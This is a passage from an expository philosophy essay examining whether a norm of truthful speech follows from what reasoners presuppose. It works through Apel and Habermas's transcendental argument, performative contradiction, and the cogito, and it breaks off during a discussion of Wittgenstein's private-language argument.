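# Whether norms of truthful communication follow from the presuppositions of reasoning

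## The claim and the five steps of the argument

Philosophers have defended honesty by appealing to its good effects, the trust it sustains, and divine command. A smaller group argues that honesty in speech needs no such support, because anyone who reasons has already accepted it. On this view, people who give reasons for denying that one ought to speak truthfully rely on the norm they deny. The best-known versions come from the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017) and Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who from the 1970s on based an account of morality on what people take for granted when they argue. They make a transcendental argument, which is an argument that something must hold, or that people must accept it, because something undeniable would be impossible without it.

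Suppose someone argues that there is nothing wrong with lying in argument. She says that lying in a debate is like bluffing at poker. Everyone at the table knows that bluffs occur, so a player who falls for one has no complaint, and neither does a hearer who falls for a debater's lie. She offers this comparison as a reason for her hearers to change their minds. In doing so, has she already accepted that lying in argument is wrong?

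Apel and Habermas would answer yes. She offers the comparison as something she believes and asks her hearers to weigh it as such. If she added that she did not believe it, they would no longer know what she was offering them. A sceptic will reply that she only needs to appear to believe it, as a good bluffer does. Both answers have some appeal, and choosing between them requires fairly strict definitions of words like "truthful", "norm" and "accept".

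### Truth, truthfulness and accuracy

Reasoning here means drawing conclusions, silently or aloud, from considerations that one takes to support them. It includes working out what to do as well as what to think. Assertion is a speech act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, to assert is to claim that something is the case, which takes more than uttering the right words. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is raining. Asserting is usually described as putting a statement forward as true. That description is enough here, although people who guess also put statements forward as true in some weaker way, and philosophers still argue about the difference.

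An assertion is true if things are as the speaker claims, and truthful, or sincere, if the speaker believes it. It can be either one without the other, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) show. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it but is honestly mistaken, so his assertion is truthful but false. The second comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", set in the Spanish Civil War. Pablo Ibbieta, whom the Fascists have sentenced to death, tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the most widely accepted definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention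 that the other person believe it. The statement does not have to be false, so Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true.

Augustine drew the same line in *On Lying* some sixteen centuries ago, where he held that whether a man lies depends on "the sense of his own mind" and not on how things are. He added that someone who believes what he ought not to believe, or thinks he knows what he does not know, is not lying if he reports his belief faithfully, but is still to blame, even if the belief happens to be true. This speaker lacks accuracy, which means taking care that one's beliefs are true, whether or not one tells anyone. A castaway with nobody to talk to can still be careful or careless in forming beliefs about the tides, but it is much less clear whether truthfulness applies to the castaway at all.

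Truthfulness in this sense, saying only what one believes, also allows a lot of deception. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. In the traditional terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Mary tries to mislead John but does not lie to him. An argument that established only a norm of truthfulness would not show that her answer was wrong.

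### Norms and presuppositions

Norms differ in what goes wrong when someone ignores them. A chess player who moves a bishop straight up the board has stopped playing chess, rather than played it badly, because the rule for bishops is constitutive, meaning that it partly defines the game. Leaving her queen undefended is a prudential mistake, since it damages only her own prospects of winning. If she drugs her opponent's coffee, she does something morally wrong, even if this serves her ends.

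A norm of truthfulness could be any of these. The woman who made the poker comparison can accept the prudential version, which tells debaters to lie rarely and skillfully because those who get caught lose their audience. But she denies that a liar wrongs anybody. Apel hoped to derive the moral norm, on which lying does wrong someone, from the act of arguing itself.

The constitutive version is ambiguous, and Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, traces the ambiguity through the recent literature. On the orthodox account, which John Searle developed in the 1960s, nobody can break a constitutive rule. A player who leaves the enemy king an escape, for example, has not given checkmate at all. Timothy Williamson uses the term differently. He proposed that a single constitutive rule governs assertion, that one must assert only what one knows, but he allows that a speaker who breaks the rule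 has still made an assertion. If sincerity were a constitutive rule of assertion in Searle's sense, liars would never assert anything. In Williamson's sense, they do assert and are open to criticism for being insincere. Marsili thinks that people have been treating two rules as one: a definition, on which to assert something is to say it while under a certain obligation, and the obligation itself, which speakers can and do break. A norm against lying has to be the kind of rule that speakers can break, because otherwise no liar could violate it.

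"Presupposition" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a condition of an act, which must be true for the act to occur, or a commitment of the agent, which she must accept in order to perform the act, whether or not it is true. When someone stops a passer-by to ask the time, the existence of a language in which to ask is a condition of her act, even if she has never thought about it. Her assumption that the passer-by might know the time is a commitment. Her question would make no sense as a question without it, but the assumption is false if he has no watch. Accepting a commitment need not involve conscious thought. It is enough that she could not disown it and go on asking in earnest.

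The philosopher Boris Rähme makes both notions more exact in *Ambition, Modesty, and Performative Inconsistency*. He defines the performative presuppositions of an assertion as whatever follows, logically or conceptually, from the fact that the speaker asserts it, which makes them conditions of the act. He also describes what people must take to be true to make rational sense of themselves as participants in a practice, and these are commitments.

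Logicians also use the word "presupposition". In an example of Gottlob Frege's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a speaker who asserts that Kepler died in misery presupposes that the name "Kepler" refers to someone. A speaker who denies that Kepler died in misery presupposes the same thing. Apel and Habermas make a roughly similar but bolder claim, that a speaker remains committed to truthfulness even when denying truthfulness itself.

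### The five steps

Neither of them lays the argument out quite as follows, and Habermas in particular came to hold back from parts of it. Taken apart, it runs:

1. The subject reasons, and cannot rationally deny it.
2. Reasoning depends on argument with other possible speakers.
3. Such argument requires accepting a norm of truthfulness.
4. Whoever must accept a norm in order to reason is bound by it.
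5. The norm holds in all communication, not only in argument.

Step 1 is meant to give the argument a starting point that no opponent can refuse. Anyone who gives a reason for denying that she reasons is reasoning. Rähme describes the strategy as looking for what nobody can rationally deny by asking what people presuppose when they try to deny anything at all.

Step 2 addresses people who keep their reasoning to themselves. The woman with the poker comparison argues in public, so step 3 applies to her directly. Someone who has the same thoughts but never shares them makes no assertions to anybody, and it is not obvious what truthfulness could require of him. Apel (1978), in *Transcendental Semiotics and the Paradigms of First Philosophy*, includes him by drawing on Plato's description of thought as a voiceless dialogue of the soul with itself. Apel holds that solitary thought must share in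 the structure of public argumentation. The other speakers need not be present, or even exist, because Apel's "communication community" includes everyone, actual or possible, to whom one would have to justify a claim.

Step 3 introduces truthfulness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas's rules of argument include a rule of sincerity, under which whoever joins in an argument undertakes, at least tacitly, to assert only what she believes. This commits her to accepting that she ought to be truthful, but she could still lie, just as people make promises and break them. Step 3 is therefore compatible with any amount of actual lying.

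Steps 1 to 3 concern what a reasoner must accept. Step 4 draws a conclusion about what she ought to do. An opponent could grant the first three steps, agreeing that she cannot argue without accepting the norm, and still not grant that she ought to follow it. The kind of norm also matters at step 4, because being bound as an arguer, the way a chess player is bound by the rule for bishops, may fall well short of being morally bound.

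Step 5 extends the norm beyond discourse, Habermas's word for argument in which people try to settle a disputed claim by reasons alone. Most talk is not discourse, since people also haggle, flatter and give directions. A norm that held only in discourse would condemn a lie told in a seminar but not one told by a used-car dealer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Habermas's two grounds for the extension. First, he holds that in every speech act the speaker implicitly vouches for three things, which he calls validity claims. These are that the utterance is true, that it is right by the norms of the situation, and that it is truthful. Second, he holds that strategic speech, which is meant to influence hearers for the speaker's own ends, depends on speech that aims at understanding. The dealer's sales talk, for example, works only because the customer takes it for an honest description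 of the car.

### From Aristotle to Habermas

Aristotle used this manoeuvre in the *Metaphysics* to defend the principle that the same attribute cannot belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. He thought the principle could not be proved, because no premise is more certain, and demanding a proof of everything leads to an infinite regress. But he thought one could refute a person who denied it, "if our opponent will only say something". A single word is enough, so long as it signifies something both to the speaker and to someone else. Suppose the word is "man" and means "two-footed animal". Then whatever is a man must be a two-footed animal, and cannot at the same time fail to be one. The opponent, by speaking, has himself accepted one definite thing that is not "so and not so".

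If an opponent of the principle of non-contradiction refuses to speak, Aristotle declines to argue with him and calls him no better than a vegetable. His reason is that a man who means nothing "will not be capable of reasoning, either with himself or with another" (*Metaphysics, Book 4*, trans. W. D. Ross). Aristotle also argues from the silent opponent's conduct. The opponent walks to Megara when he thinks he ought to and does not walk into wells, so he evidently judges some things to be so and others not. Scholars disagree about what these arguments achieve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, Aristotle may be trying to show that the principle is true, or only that nobody can disbelieve it.

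Immanuel Kant turned the manoeuvre into a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) describes a Kantian argument of this type as one that begins with a compelling premise about our thought, experience or knowledge and reasons to an unobvious presupposition of that premise. The encyclopedia's *Transcendental Arguments* gives the general form: X is a necessary condition for the possibility of Y; Y is the case; therefore X is the case. Y should be something the sceptic grants, usually about her own mind, and X something she doubts. Kant's model case, the Refutation of Idealism, argues against doubts about the external world. It starts from your awareness that your thoughts and sensations come in a certain order in time. To be aware of that order, you must be aware of something that lasts from the earlier state to the later. Your sensations do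 not last, and when you look inward you find no permanent self, so the lasting thing must be an object outside you.

The necessity must be stricter than the kind that science discovers. Reasoners need oxygen, but we can imagine reasoners who don't, and a sceptic about morality can admit the need without conceding anything. Rähme points out that the phrase "necessary condition for the possibility of" needs careful handling. If free will is such a condition of agency, this means that, necessarily, if we are agents, we have free will, not that the mere possibility of agents proves we have it. For truthfulness, the matching claim would be that, necessarily, anyone who reasons accepts the norm.

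Kant had asked what a single mind needs in order to experience objects. In a 1973 essay, Apel asked instead what people need in order to argue with one another. He believed that the answer included the norms of a minimal ethics, and he claimed an "ultimate" justification for them (in German, *Letztbegründung*), meaning that nobody can dispute them without using them. Habermas adopted much of this argument in 1983 but claimed less for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that showing that a speaker contradicts the presuppositions of her own speech helps to identify the rules of argument but does not justify them, and that no substantive moral norm follows directly from those rules.

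## What a performative contradiction shows

Apel and Habermas charge people who deny the norms of argument with a performative contradiction, a conflict between what a speaker says and what her act of saying it presupposes. The stock example is saying "I do not exist". A dispute over Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" (*cogito, ergo sum*) did much to shape how philosophers understand that sentence.

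### Descartes's performance

The word "therefore" suggests that Descartes inferred his existence from a premise about his thinking. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka (1962) argued in *Cogito, ergo sum* that this inference would not have helped him. In textbook logic, B(a), "a has the property B", implies (∃x)(x = a), "something is identical with a", so "I think" does imply "I exist". But so does "I walk", as Pierre Gassendi had already objected to Descartes. Both inferences work only because textbook logic assumes that every name stands for something that exists, so anyone who puts "I think" into that form has already assumed her own existence. Without that assumption the inference fails, which Hintikka illustrates with Hamlet, who thought many things although it doesn't follow that he existed.

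Hintikka looked instead at what happens when somebody tries to assert the opposite. Nothing is wrong with the sentence "De Gaulle does not exist" itself, and most people could sensibly say it, but Charles de Gaulle would baffle his hearers by saying it. Hintikka calls a sentence p existentially inconsistent for a speaker a to utter if "p, and a exists" is inconsistent. Speakers normally want their hearers to believe their statements, and de Gaulle cannot get anyone who recognises him to believe this one by saying it. "I do not exist" fails in the same way for every speaker, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Saying "I exist" verifies it, whoever the speaker is.

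On this reading, Descartes is both speaker and audience. He tries to persuade himself that he does not exist, and the attempt shows him that he does. He can consider the possibility that he does not exist, but he cannot convince himself of it. "I think" refers to this performance, and Hintikka compares its relation to "I am" to that of a musician's playing to the music.

Roger Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, doubted that a performance could do without the inference. He imagined a millionaire who tapes his will, beginning "Now that I do not exist …", to be played after his death. By then the words seem to be true. One can insist that he asserted them only when he recorded them, while he still existed. But a hearer who reasons this way relies on a general truth, that whoever asserts something exists. Given that truth, any remark on the telephone, such as one about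 the weather, would show that somebody was on the line. "I do not exist" is peculiar only because the hearer's conclusion contradicts the remark.

Mitton meant this as an objection to Hintikka's interpretation, since Descartes denied making the inference. Whether or not the objection succeeds, it shows that the contradiction depends on a premise about what asserting involves. Nobody disputes that asserters exist, but it is much more doubtful that they must accept a norm of truthfulness.

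### A definition

According to *Contradictions and Paradoxes*, Habermas took the idea of a performative contradiction from Apel and illustrates it with the sentence "I hereby doubt that I exist". He defines an assertion as contradictory if it rests on non-accidental presuppositions that conflict with what the speaker asserts. This definition leaves open which presuppositions an assertion has. In *The Logic of Assertion and Pragmatic Inconsistency*, Jill Humphries (1973) had complained about the same gap in the debate over Descartes, where nobody had clearly defined the inconsistency in "I do not exist".

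Rähme's *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten* (2016) gives a test for performative inconsistency. A speaker S's attempt to assert p is performatively inconsistent if p is consistent on its own, but p and "S asserts that p" cannot both be true. The first condition excludes sentences like "It is raining and it is not raining", which are contradictory whoever says them. If the conflict does not follow from logic alone, anyone who alleges it must supply a conceptual truth about assertion that shows why the two cannot both be true.

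If someone says "I am asserting nothing", what she says is logically inconsistent with the fact that she asserts it. But a bystander could consistently say that she is asserting nothing. Rähme calls inconsistencies that depend on the speaker in this way local. "No one ever asserts anything" is globally inconsistent, because it is false if anyone asserts anything, so no speaker can consistently assert it. Apel needs global inconsistency, because if only certain speakers were unable to deny the norm of truthfulness, he could not conclude that everyone who argues has accepted it.

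Some performative contradictions depend on a premise about assertion. Rähme's example is the claim that no one ever raises a truth claim for anything. In his minimal sense, a speaker raises a truth claim for p if her utterance would be faulty should p turn out not to be so. Logic alone does not rule out asserting that nobody does this. A contradiction appears only if we add that whoever asserts something raises a truth claim for it. That premise seems hard to deny, but Rähme thinks people can reasonably disagree about such theses about assertion. He therefore rejects Apel's view that a performative contradiction refutes a statement infallibly.

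He also holds that performatively inconsistent attempts fail. The speaker utters the words but asserts nothing, much as someone who says "I bet you ten pounds" in an empty room makes no bet. Oddly, if the woman who says "I am asserting nothing" fails in her attempt, and is not asserting something else at the same time, then she is asserting nothing, so what she tried to assert is true.

One could say instead that she succeeds in asserting her statement, and that asserting it makes it false. Marcel Niquet, who revised Apel's theory, takes this view of local contradictions. It is incompatible with Rähme's view, because an assertion can falsify itself only if somebody makes it. On Rähme's view, nobody can assert the statement, and inferring from this that it is false takes a further premise, which belongs to step 4 of the argument.

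### Four harder sentences

A norm of truthfulness concerns the relation between what people say and what they believe, so the definition has to be tried on sentences about that relation. The results depend on which thesis about assertion one adds. The strongest candidate is that whoever asserts something believes it. A weaker one, close to Habermas's view, is that whoever asserts something vouches for believing it, whether or not she does. One might also hold that whoever asserts something has an obligation to assert only what she believes. With Rähme's definition, the theses give these results:

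| What the speaker says | Asserters believe what they assert | Asserters vouch for believing it | Asserters ought to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining but I don't believe it" | contradictory | consistent | consistent |
| "I am lying to you now" | contradictory | consistent | consistent |
| "One may assert whatever serves one's interests" | consistent | consistent | contradictory |
| "This car has had one owner" (an unannounced lie) | not an assertion | consistent | consistent |

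The British philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining but I don't believe it", which sound absurd but can be true. It may be raining while the speaker thinks it is dry, and a friend could report both facts about her. The sentence can be true even when she asserts it, because people can assert things they don't believe, as liars do. If asserting something required believing it, the second half of her sentence would be false whenever she asserted it.

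On either of the other theses, her sentence describes a possible situation, in which she vouches for a belief she lacks or fails to meet an obligation. The vouching also explains why the sentence is absurd, because she vouches for a belief in the first half and denies having it in the second. People who count commitments among the presuppositions of speech may want to call this a performative contradiction. Rähme doesn't decide whether it is one, but he points out that if Moore's sentence is a performative contradiction, a performative contradiction does not always show that a statement is false.

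"I am lying to you now" is simply a confession if the speaker means a story she has just told. But suppose she means this very remark. If she believes it, she is not lying, so the remark is sincere but false. If she thinks it false and hopes to be believed, she is lying, so the remark is true, as Ibbieta's lie about the cemetery was. In both cases she is wrong about whether she is lying, and she would probably notice this if she thought about it. It is therefore a strange remark for a clear-headed person to make in earnest, but her asserting it does not rule out its being true. It would do so if people always believed what they asserted, setting aside those who believe and disbelieve the same thing at once.

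The remark is also a poor way to deceive anybody, since it puts the hearer on guard. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) quotes the philosopher O'Connor on "pragmatic paradoxes", in which announcing an action makes it impossible to carry out. The speaker could have lied if he hadn't announced it, just as a host could have thrown a surprise party if he hadn't told the guest of honour the date.

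The third sentence comes from Matthias Kettner's *Argumentative Discourse* (2017), which defends Apel's approach. In Kettner's example, a participant in discourse asserts, without qualification, that people may assert whatever they want if they think it will further their interests. Kettner argues that if she were right, everyone could assert or deny whatever they wanted, and it would no longer make sense to intend to convince anyone. This applies to her too, so her hearers cannot take her to be making a serious claim. Her position is close to that of the woman who compared lying in debate to bluffing at poker.

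Kettner is too quick to infer what people would do from what they are permitted to do. Poker players may bluff whenever they think it will pay, but the other players can still learn something from a large bet, because bluffing is risky and most players do it only some of the time. Similarly, people permitted to lie would often have an interest in telling the truth. Hearers can also assess the woman's poker comparison without knowing whether she believes it, because they can think about poker and debates for themselves.

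Her position does become contradictory if asserting something obligates a person to assert only what they believe. She would take on that obligation by asserting anything, but her statement that people may assert whatever serves their interests denies it. The contradiction would be global, because anyone else who asserted anything would take on the obligation too.

Vouching for one's belief is not enough to produce this result. A smuggler who signs a customs form vouches for its contents, even if he thinks there is nothing wrong with signing a false one. The obligation must also be of the same kind as the permission. A player who says that it is morally permissible to move a bishop straight up the board does not contradict the chess rule against it. Likewise, if the obligation to be truthful were only a rule of asserting, a speaker could consistently say that breaking it is morally permissible.

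The last case is an ordinary lie. A used-car dealer says a car has had one owner, although he knows it has had four. His statement is about the car, and nothing in it conflicts with the fact that he asserts it. Lies are assertions, so asserting does not require belief. If it did, he would have asserted nothing, and so he still would not have contradicted himself. If there is an obligation to be truthful, he has violated it, but the violation is compatible with everything that follows from his having made the assertion. He has misrepresented what he believes, which is insincerity and not a performative contradiction.

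### Breaking a norm and denying it

The poker woman believes what she says, so she denies the norm of truthfulness without breaking it. The dealer breaks the norm but says nothing about it, and may even agree that lying is wrong. A charge of performative contradiction applies only to denials, so it does not apply to him. Apel and Habermas would need another argument to show that he has accepted the norm and acts against it.

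The charge of self-contradiction against the poker woman succeeds only if the concept of assertion already includes a norm of truthfulness. Whether it does depends on what assertion is, and the charge cannot settle that, because anyone who makes it has already assumed the norm. This is a serious problem for step 3, which says that argument requires accepting the norm. If the only evidence for step 3 were that denials of the norm contradict themselves, the argument would be circular.

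A defender might reply that people notice the absurdity first and work out the rule from it, as one can learn a language's grammar from sentences that sound wrong to its speakers. This is roughly the modest use of performative contradictions that Habermas came to prefer. The method is reasonable, but its results don't especially support a norm of truthfulness. Moore's sentence sounds absurd to nearly everyone, and the thesis that speakers vouch for their beliefs explains this without appealing to any obligation. "One may lie when it pays" sounds cynical rather than absurd. People disagree with it, but they can easily see what its supporters want them to believe.

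### Self-refuting statements and pointless ones

Some statements that seem to refute themselves may be true, even though there is no point in making them. Others cannot be true however anyone presents them. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* takes an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, "John knows that John knows nothing". If John knew this, he would know something. Mackie calls such cases absolute self-refutation.

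Adrian Bardon (2005), in *Performative Transcendental Arguments*, divides the remaining cases into two kinds. He calls a proposition performatively self-falsifying if nobody could meaningfully affirm it unless it were false, as with "It is impossible to affirm anything". A self-stultifying proposition may be true, but if it is, nobody can rationally defend it. His example is "I never have good reason for the statements I make". The philosopher Hugo Meynell had called this statement self-destructive and concluded that it must be false. Bardon replies that it is either false or unwarranted, since someone who never has grounds for what he says could make the statement and be right by accident.

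Bardon puts in the same group an argument by C. I. Lewis that bears directly on norms of speech. Lewis argues against the claim that there are no valid imperatives of right doing. He says that an affirmation is justified only if it obeys certain constraints, whereas the claim denies that there are constraints on any kind of action, including affirming. If Bardon has classified the case correctly, Lewis has shown at most that nobody could justifiably affirm that there are no such imperatives, not that there are any.

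Two more of Kettner's examples seem to merit the same treatment. One speaker asserts that judging reasons is wholly arbitrary, and another that argument is nothing but a power game for winning people over. Kettner points out that if either were right, the speaker could offer no reason that ought to convince anybody. This is a better objection than the one he makes to the person who claims a right to say whatever serves her interests, because a permission to lie does not make reasons any worse. But it still does not show that the two speakers are wrong, only that they are not entitled to expect agreement.

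That may be enough for Kettner's purposes. He defines a performative self-contradiction as a conflict between the content a speaker puts forward as valid and the presuppositions discourse needs to achieve its aim. Those who want to continue the discourse will see someone who persists in such a contradiction as having dropped out of it. This affects the speaker's standing as a participant, but it doesn't settle whether what she says is true, unless one also accepts Kettner's view that validity is nothing more than what people who reason together construct.

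Even self-falsification in Bardon's sense depends heavily on background assumptions. His list of candidates includes "There is no supreme being". Descartes argued that only a supreme being could be the source of our idea of one. If he was right, nobody could even think "There is no supreme being" unless it were false. "The passage of time is an illusion" also falsifies itself if, as P. J. Zwart claimed, every act of thinking or asserting involves one thing coming after another. Descartes's argument doesn't usually trouble atheists, because they reject his premise about where the idea comes from. The poker woman can likewise reject a premise about truthfulness. Bardon accepts that these arguments leave sceptics with a choice between their scepticism and some other deep commitment.

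### Contradictions and paradoxes

Habermas's best-known targets were the French poststructuralists, among them Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. He accused them of attacking reason as a whole while relying on it to make the attack. *Contradictions and Paradoxes* questions whether they must therefore take something back, as people normally expect of a speaker accused of contradicting herself. The paper distinguishes contradictions, which one can in principle resolve by giving up one side, from paradoxes, in which both sides hold and no argument removes the tension. It classes the poststructuralists' difficulty as a paradox.

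Derrida agreed with Habermas that nobody can criticise reason from outside. Foucault had hoped to write a history of madness itself, rather than of what psychiatrists say about it. Derrida objected that anyone writing such a history would have to use the language of reason, and so would betray the people they were speaking for. But he did not think Foucault could avoid this by arguing more carefully. In Derrida's view, reason needs foundations but cannot have them, and philosophers have to work within that predicament.

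This view gets some support from the Münchhausen trilemma, which holds that every attempt to justify first principles ends in dogma, a circle or an infinite regress. Apel offered his ultimate justification as a way out, and Habermas adopted a weaker form of this reply. *Contradictions and Paradoxes* argues that Habermas makes the problem look manageable by treating a paradox as if it were a contradiction.

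Derrida's point is strongest in a dispute about reason as a whole, because neither side can judge the matter from outside reason. It therefore challenges Apel's claim to have found an ultimate justification, but it applies less well to a dispute about truthfulness. The poker woman does not dispute reason, and she argues from a comparison in the ordinary way. If truthfulness is part of asserting something, she can withdraw her denial and go on arguing, and if it isn't, she has not contradicted herself.

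## Whether reasoning needs other speakers

Someone could agree with the poker woman about lying, keep the opinion to himself and lie whenever it suited him. Nobody could accuse him of a performative contradiction, since he asserts nothing about lying. But if step 2 is right, and reasoning depends on argument with other possible speakers, even his silent thinking is subject to the norms of public argument, whatever those turn out to be.

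### What a lone reasoner must accept

A castaway interested in the tides has nobody to argue with. She believes that a certain sandbank is dry at noon, wades out to it and finds the water up to her waist. If she keeps holding that it is dry at noon because she likes the thought, it becomes doubtful that she believes it at all. Believing something means taking it to be true, so a believer will feel some pressure to give up a belief when she finds that it is false. In that sense, the castaway must accept that her beliefs are to be judged by whether they are true, though she may never have put this into words.

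She must also accept that some inferences are better than others. High water has come about fifty minutes later each day for a week, and she concludes that it will do so again tomorrow. If she thought the shapes of the clouds supported any other forecast just as well, she would only be guessing. A sceptic who denies that some inferences are better than others cannot give a reason without treating it as support for the denial. So far the transcendental strategy works well and does not require a second person.

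Jessica Taylor argues that factual claims in general rest on norms like these. Suppose someone believes there is a plate on her desk because she sees one. If asked why seeing it is a good reason, she will answer that her eyes are there to inform her about nearby objects and are working properly. In Taylor's view, this answer is a claim about what the eyes ought to do. Someone who believes a theorem because she has checked the proof is also relying on her own conduct. She is counting on herself to check proofs correctly, and must accept that she ought to. If she rejected that "ought", she would have to give up her grounds for believing the theorem.

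Critics replied that cats find their way around furniture without any notion of what their eyes ought to do. Taylor restricts the argument to reasoners who can ask what justifies their beliefs, which excludes cats. A more damaging objection is that these norms may only be ways of achieving a result. Someone who wants accurate beliefs should check proofs line by line, just as someone who wants a straight shelf should use a spirit level. Taylor comes close to conceding this when she explains "I ought to do X", roughly, as being set on making it true that one does X. Such an "ought" expresses an aim the reasoner already has, not something the reasoner owes to anybody.

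Accuracy is therefore a norm of private thought. It may be partly constitutive of belief, since a creature wholly indifferent to truth would have no beliefs, and it is certainly prudential, since a castaway who reasons carelessly could drown. But neither of these grounds makes accuracy a norm about speaking.

### Careful thinkers who lie

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the British philosopher Bernard Williams treats Accuracy and Sincerity, his name for truthfulness, as separate virtues. He imagines a small, simple society whose members need to pool what they know, because each is sometimes in a position to see what the others cannot. The group needs both virtues from everyone. But a hunter who has found game may want to keep it for himself and his family. He benefits from knowing exactly where the animals are, and equally from nobody else knowing.

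Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who worked for British intelligence in the Second World War under the name Garbo, sent the Germans reports from 27 agents he had invented. He and his case officer had to keep careful track of the facts, because the Germans could check some of what he told them. Pujol was a model of Accuracy, even though his job was to deceive. If reasoning commits people to truthfulness, Pujol should be at fault as a reasoner, apart from whether he wronged the Germans.

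Taylor tries to find such a fault. She imagines a mathematician who considers publishing false theorems in journals. The mathematician learned much of what she knows from people who once faced the same choice and presumably thought about it much as she does. If she decides to cheat, her decision is evidence that they cheated too, and so evidence against her own mathematical knowledge. In a simplified version, a hundred bureaucrats keep a company's accounts one after another. Each would like to falsify the books but cares more about knowing how much money the company has. They all reason alike, and none knows his place in the line. A bureaucrat who decides to falsify the books must therefore conclude that the figures in front of him are already false.

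The critics found this contrived, since real people do not reason in step and usually know roughly where they stand in a sequence. One of them also noted that if this worry were the main thing holding researchers back from fraud, mathematicians should commit more of it than others, because false theorems tend to come to light and a mathematician who cheats therefore has less reason to doubt what she has learned. Mathematicians seem to commit less. Even where the argument works, it applies only to people who put lies into a record they themselves rely on, so it does not cover Pujol, who did not get his news from the reports he sent to the Germans.

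### Thought as an inner conversation

To close the gap, Apel first claims that thinking requires signs. To think that something is a plate is to apply a concept, which one could also misapply. Apel (1994) holds in *¿Es la filosofía del lenguaje una clave para la fundamentación de la ética?* that nobody could do this alone, just as nobody could follow a rule alone. Both require a common language, and therefore membership in a communication community. His next premise is that whoever thinks something is true thinks it is valid for everyone, so that good reasons could in principle bring anyone to agree. Thinking is then a kind of arguing in which the thinker stands in for absent people. Apel therefore replaces Descartes's "I think" with "I argue" as the starting point that nobody can doubt. In an essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990) included in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, he concludes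 that one cannot think without recognising the norms of an ideal community of argument, which include truthfulness.

Apel differs here from Kant, who treated other people's agreement as a useful check on one's own mistakes. For Apel, agreement is part of what it means for an interpretation of the world to be valid, though any actual agreement is provisional and may be mistaken.

Apel took the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American founder of pragmatism. According to the excerpts from Apel's *Towards a Transformation of Philosophy* in Lightbringers' *Notes From*, Apel thought Peirce had replaced Kant's unity of a single consciousness with the "indefinite community of investigators" and its ultimate opinion. Peirce understood reality as what inquiry would settle on if people carried it far enough, which may take longer than a lifetime.

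Peirce also argued that a purely self-interested person cannot reason about chances. In "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878) he imagines a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. One contains twenty-five red cards and one black, the other twenty-five black and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery. Obviously he should choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce thought that a probability is a frequency in a long run of cases, and this man will draw only once. If he draws the black card, it is no comfort to him that people who choose the mostly red pack usually do well, unless he cares about those people. Peirce concluded that logic is rooted in a "social principle", and that reasoning requires us to identify our interests with those of an unlimited community.

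If this were right, it would come closer to supporting a norm of truthfulness than anything in Apel's argument does, because someone who identified with the community of inquirers would have a reason not to mislead them. But it depends on the view that probabilities exist only in long runs. Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that a probability can be a person's degree of confidence. On that view, the man with the two packs can be much more confident of drawing red from one than from the other without having any interest in anyone else's draw.

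Apel's argument also becomes more plausible when one reads "community" less literally. Kettner (2017), in *Nach den Nachrufen. Zum Gedenken an Karl-Otto Apel*, says that people can form a communication community "virtually", each in his own thoughts. He describes the community as a relation people stand in when they make and examine claims, one that always leaves room for further participants. Elsewhere he insists that the point is conceptual, not psychological or sociological. Anyone who thinks the earth is flat thinks it is flat for everybody, not only for those who already agree. A competent thinker can also take each part in a dialogue in turn, making the claim, answering it, and reporting the exchange to others.

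I think most people, including Pujol, would grant that a true claim is true for everyone. He believed that his 27 agents did not exist. That was as true for the Germans as for him, which is why he had to hide it from them. So a claim can be true for everyone even if the speaker has no duty to share it.

The comparison with dialogue doesn't help either, because inner dialogue works well without sincerity. A person thinking a question through will raise objections she does not believe and make a rival's case as strong as she can. As speaker and hearer she also knows the same things, so a lie would be pointless. Peirce described thinking as talking to the self of the next moment, and a later self can be deceived. People do this when they set a clock ten minutes fast to avoid missing a train, and they may be reasoning impeccably. The castaway would be foolish to write false times in her own tide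 table, but what she would lose is accuracy.

Peirce allowed for an exception in "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), where he says that other people's contrary opinions will shake our own, however hard we cling to them, "unless we make ourselves hermits".

### Words that only one person could understand

Apel's remark that nobody can follow a rule alone comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), or from one way of reading it. Wittgenstein imagines a man who wants to keep a diary about a sensation that has no outward signs and that he cannot define in words other people use. He concentrates on the sensation, names it "S", and writes "S" on every day he has it. To use the sign correctly, he must apply it to the same sensation as before, but his only evidence that it is the same is his impression that it is. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein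 argues that it makes no sense to speak of "right" here. Checking today's impression against his memory of the first "S" would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report was true. A word that nobody could misapply has no meaning, so "S" has none.

The castaway, by contrast, can check her words against what she sees. If she calls noon "high water" and then sees wet sand well above the waterline, she has found a mistake. Wittgenstein says that even the diarist's sign acquires a use once the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation. The argument rules out a language that nobody else could understand, but not one that nobody else happens to understand. Wittgenstein mentions people who speak only in monologue, talking to themselves as they work, and suggests that an explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate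 them.

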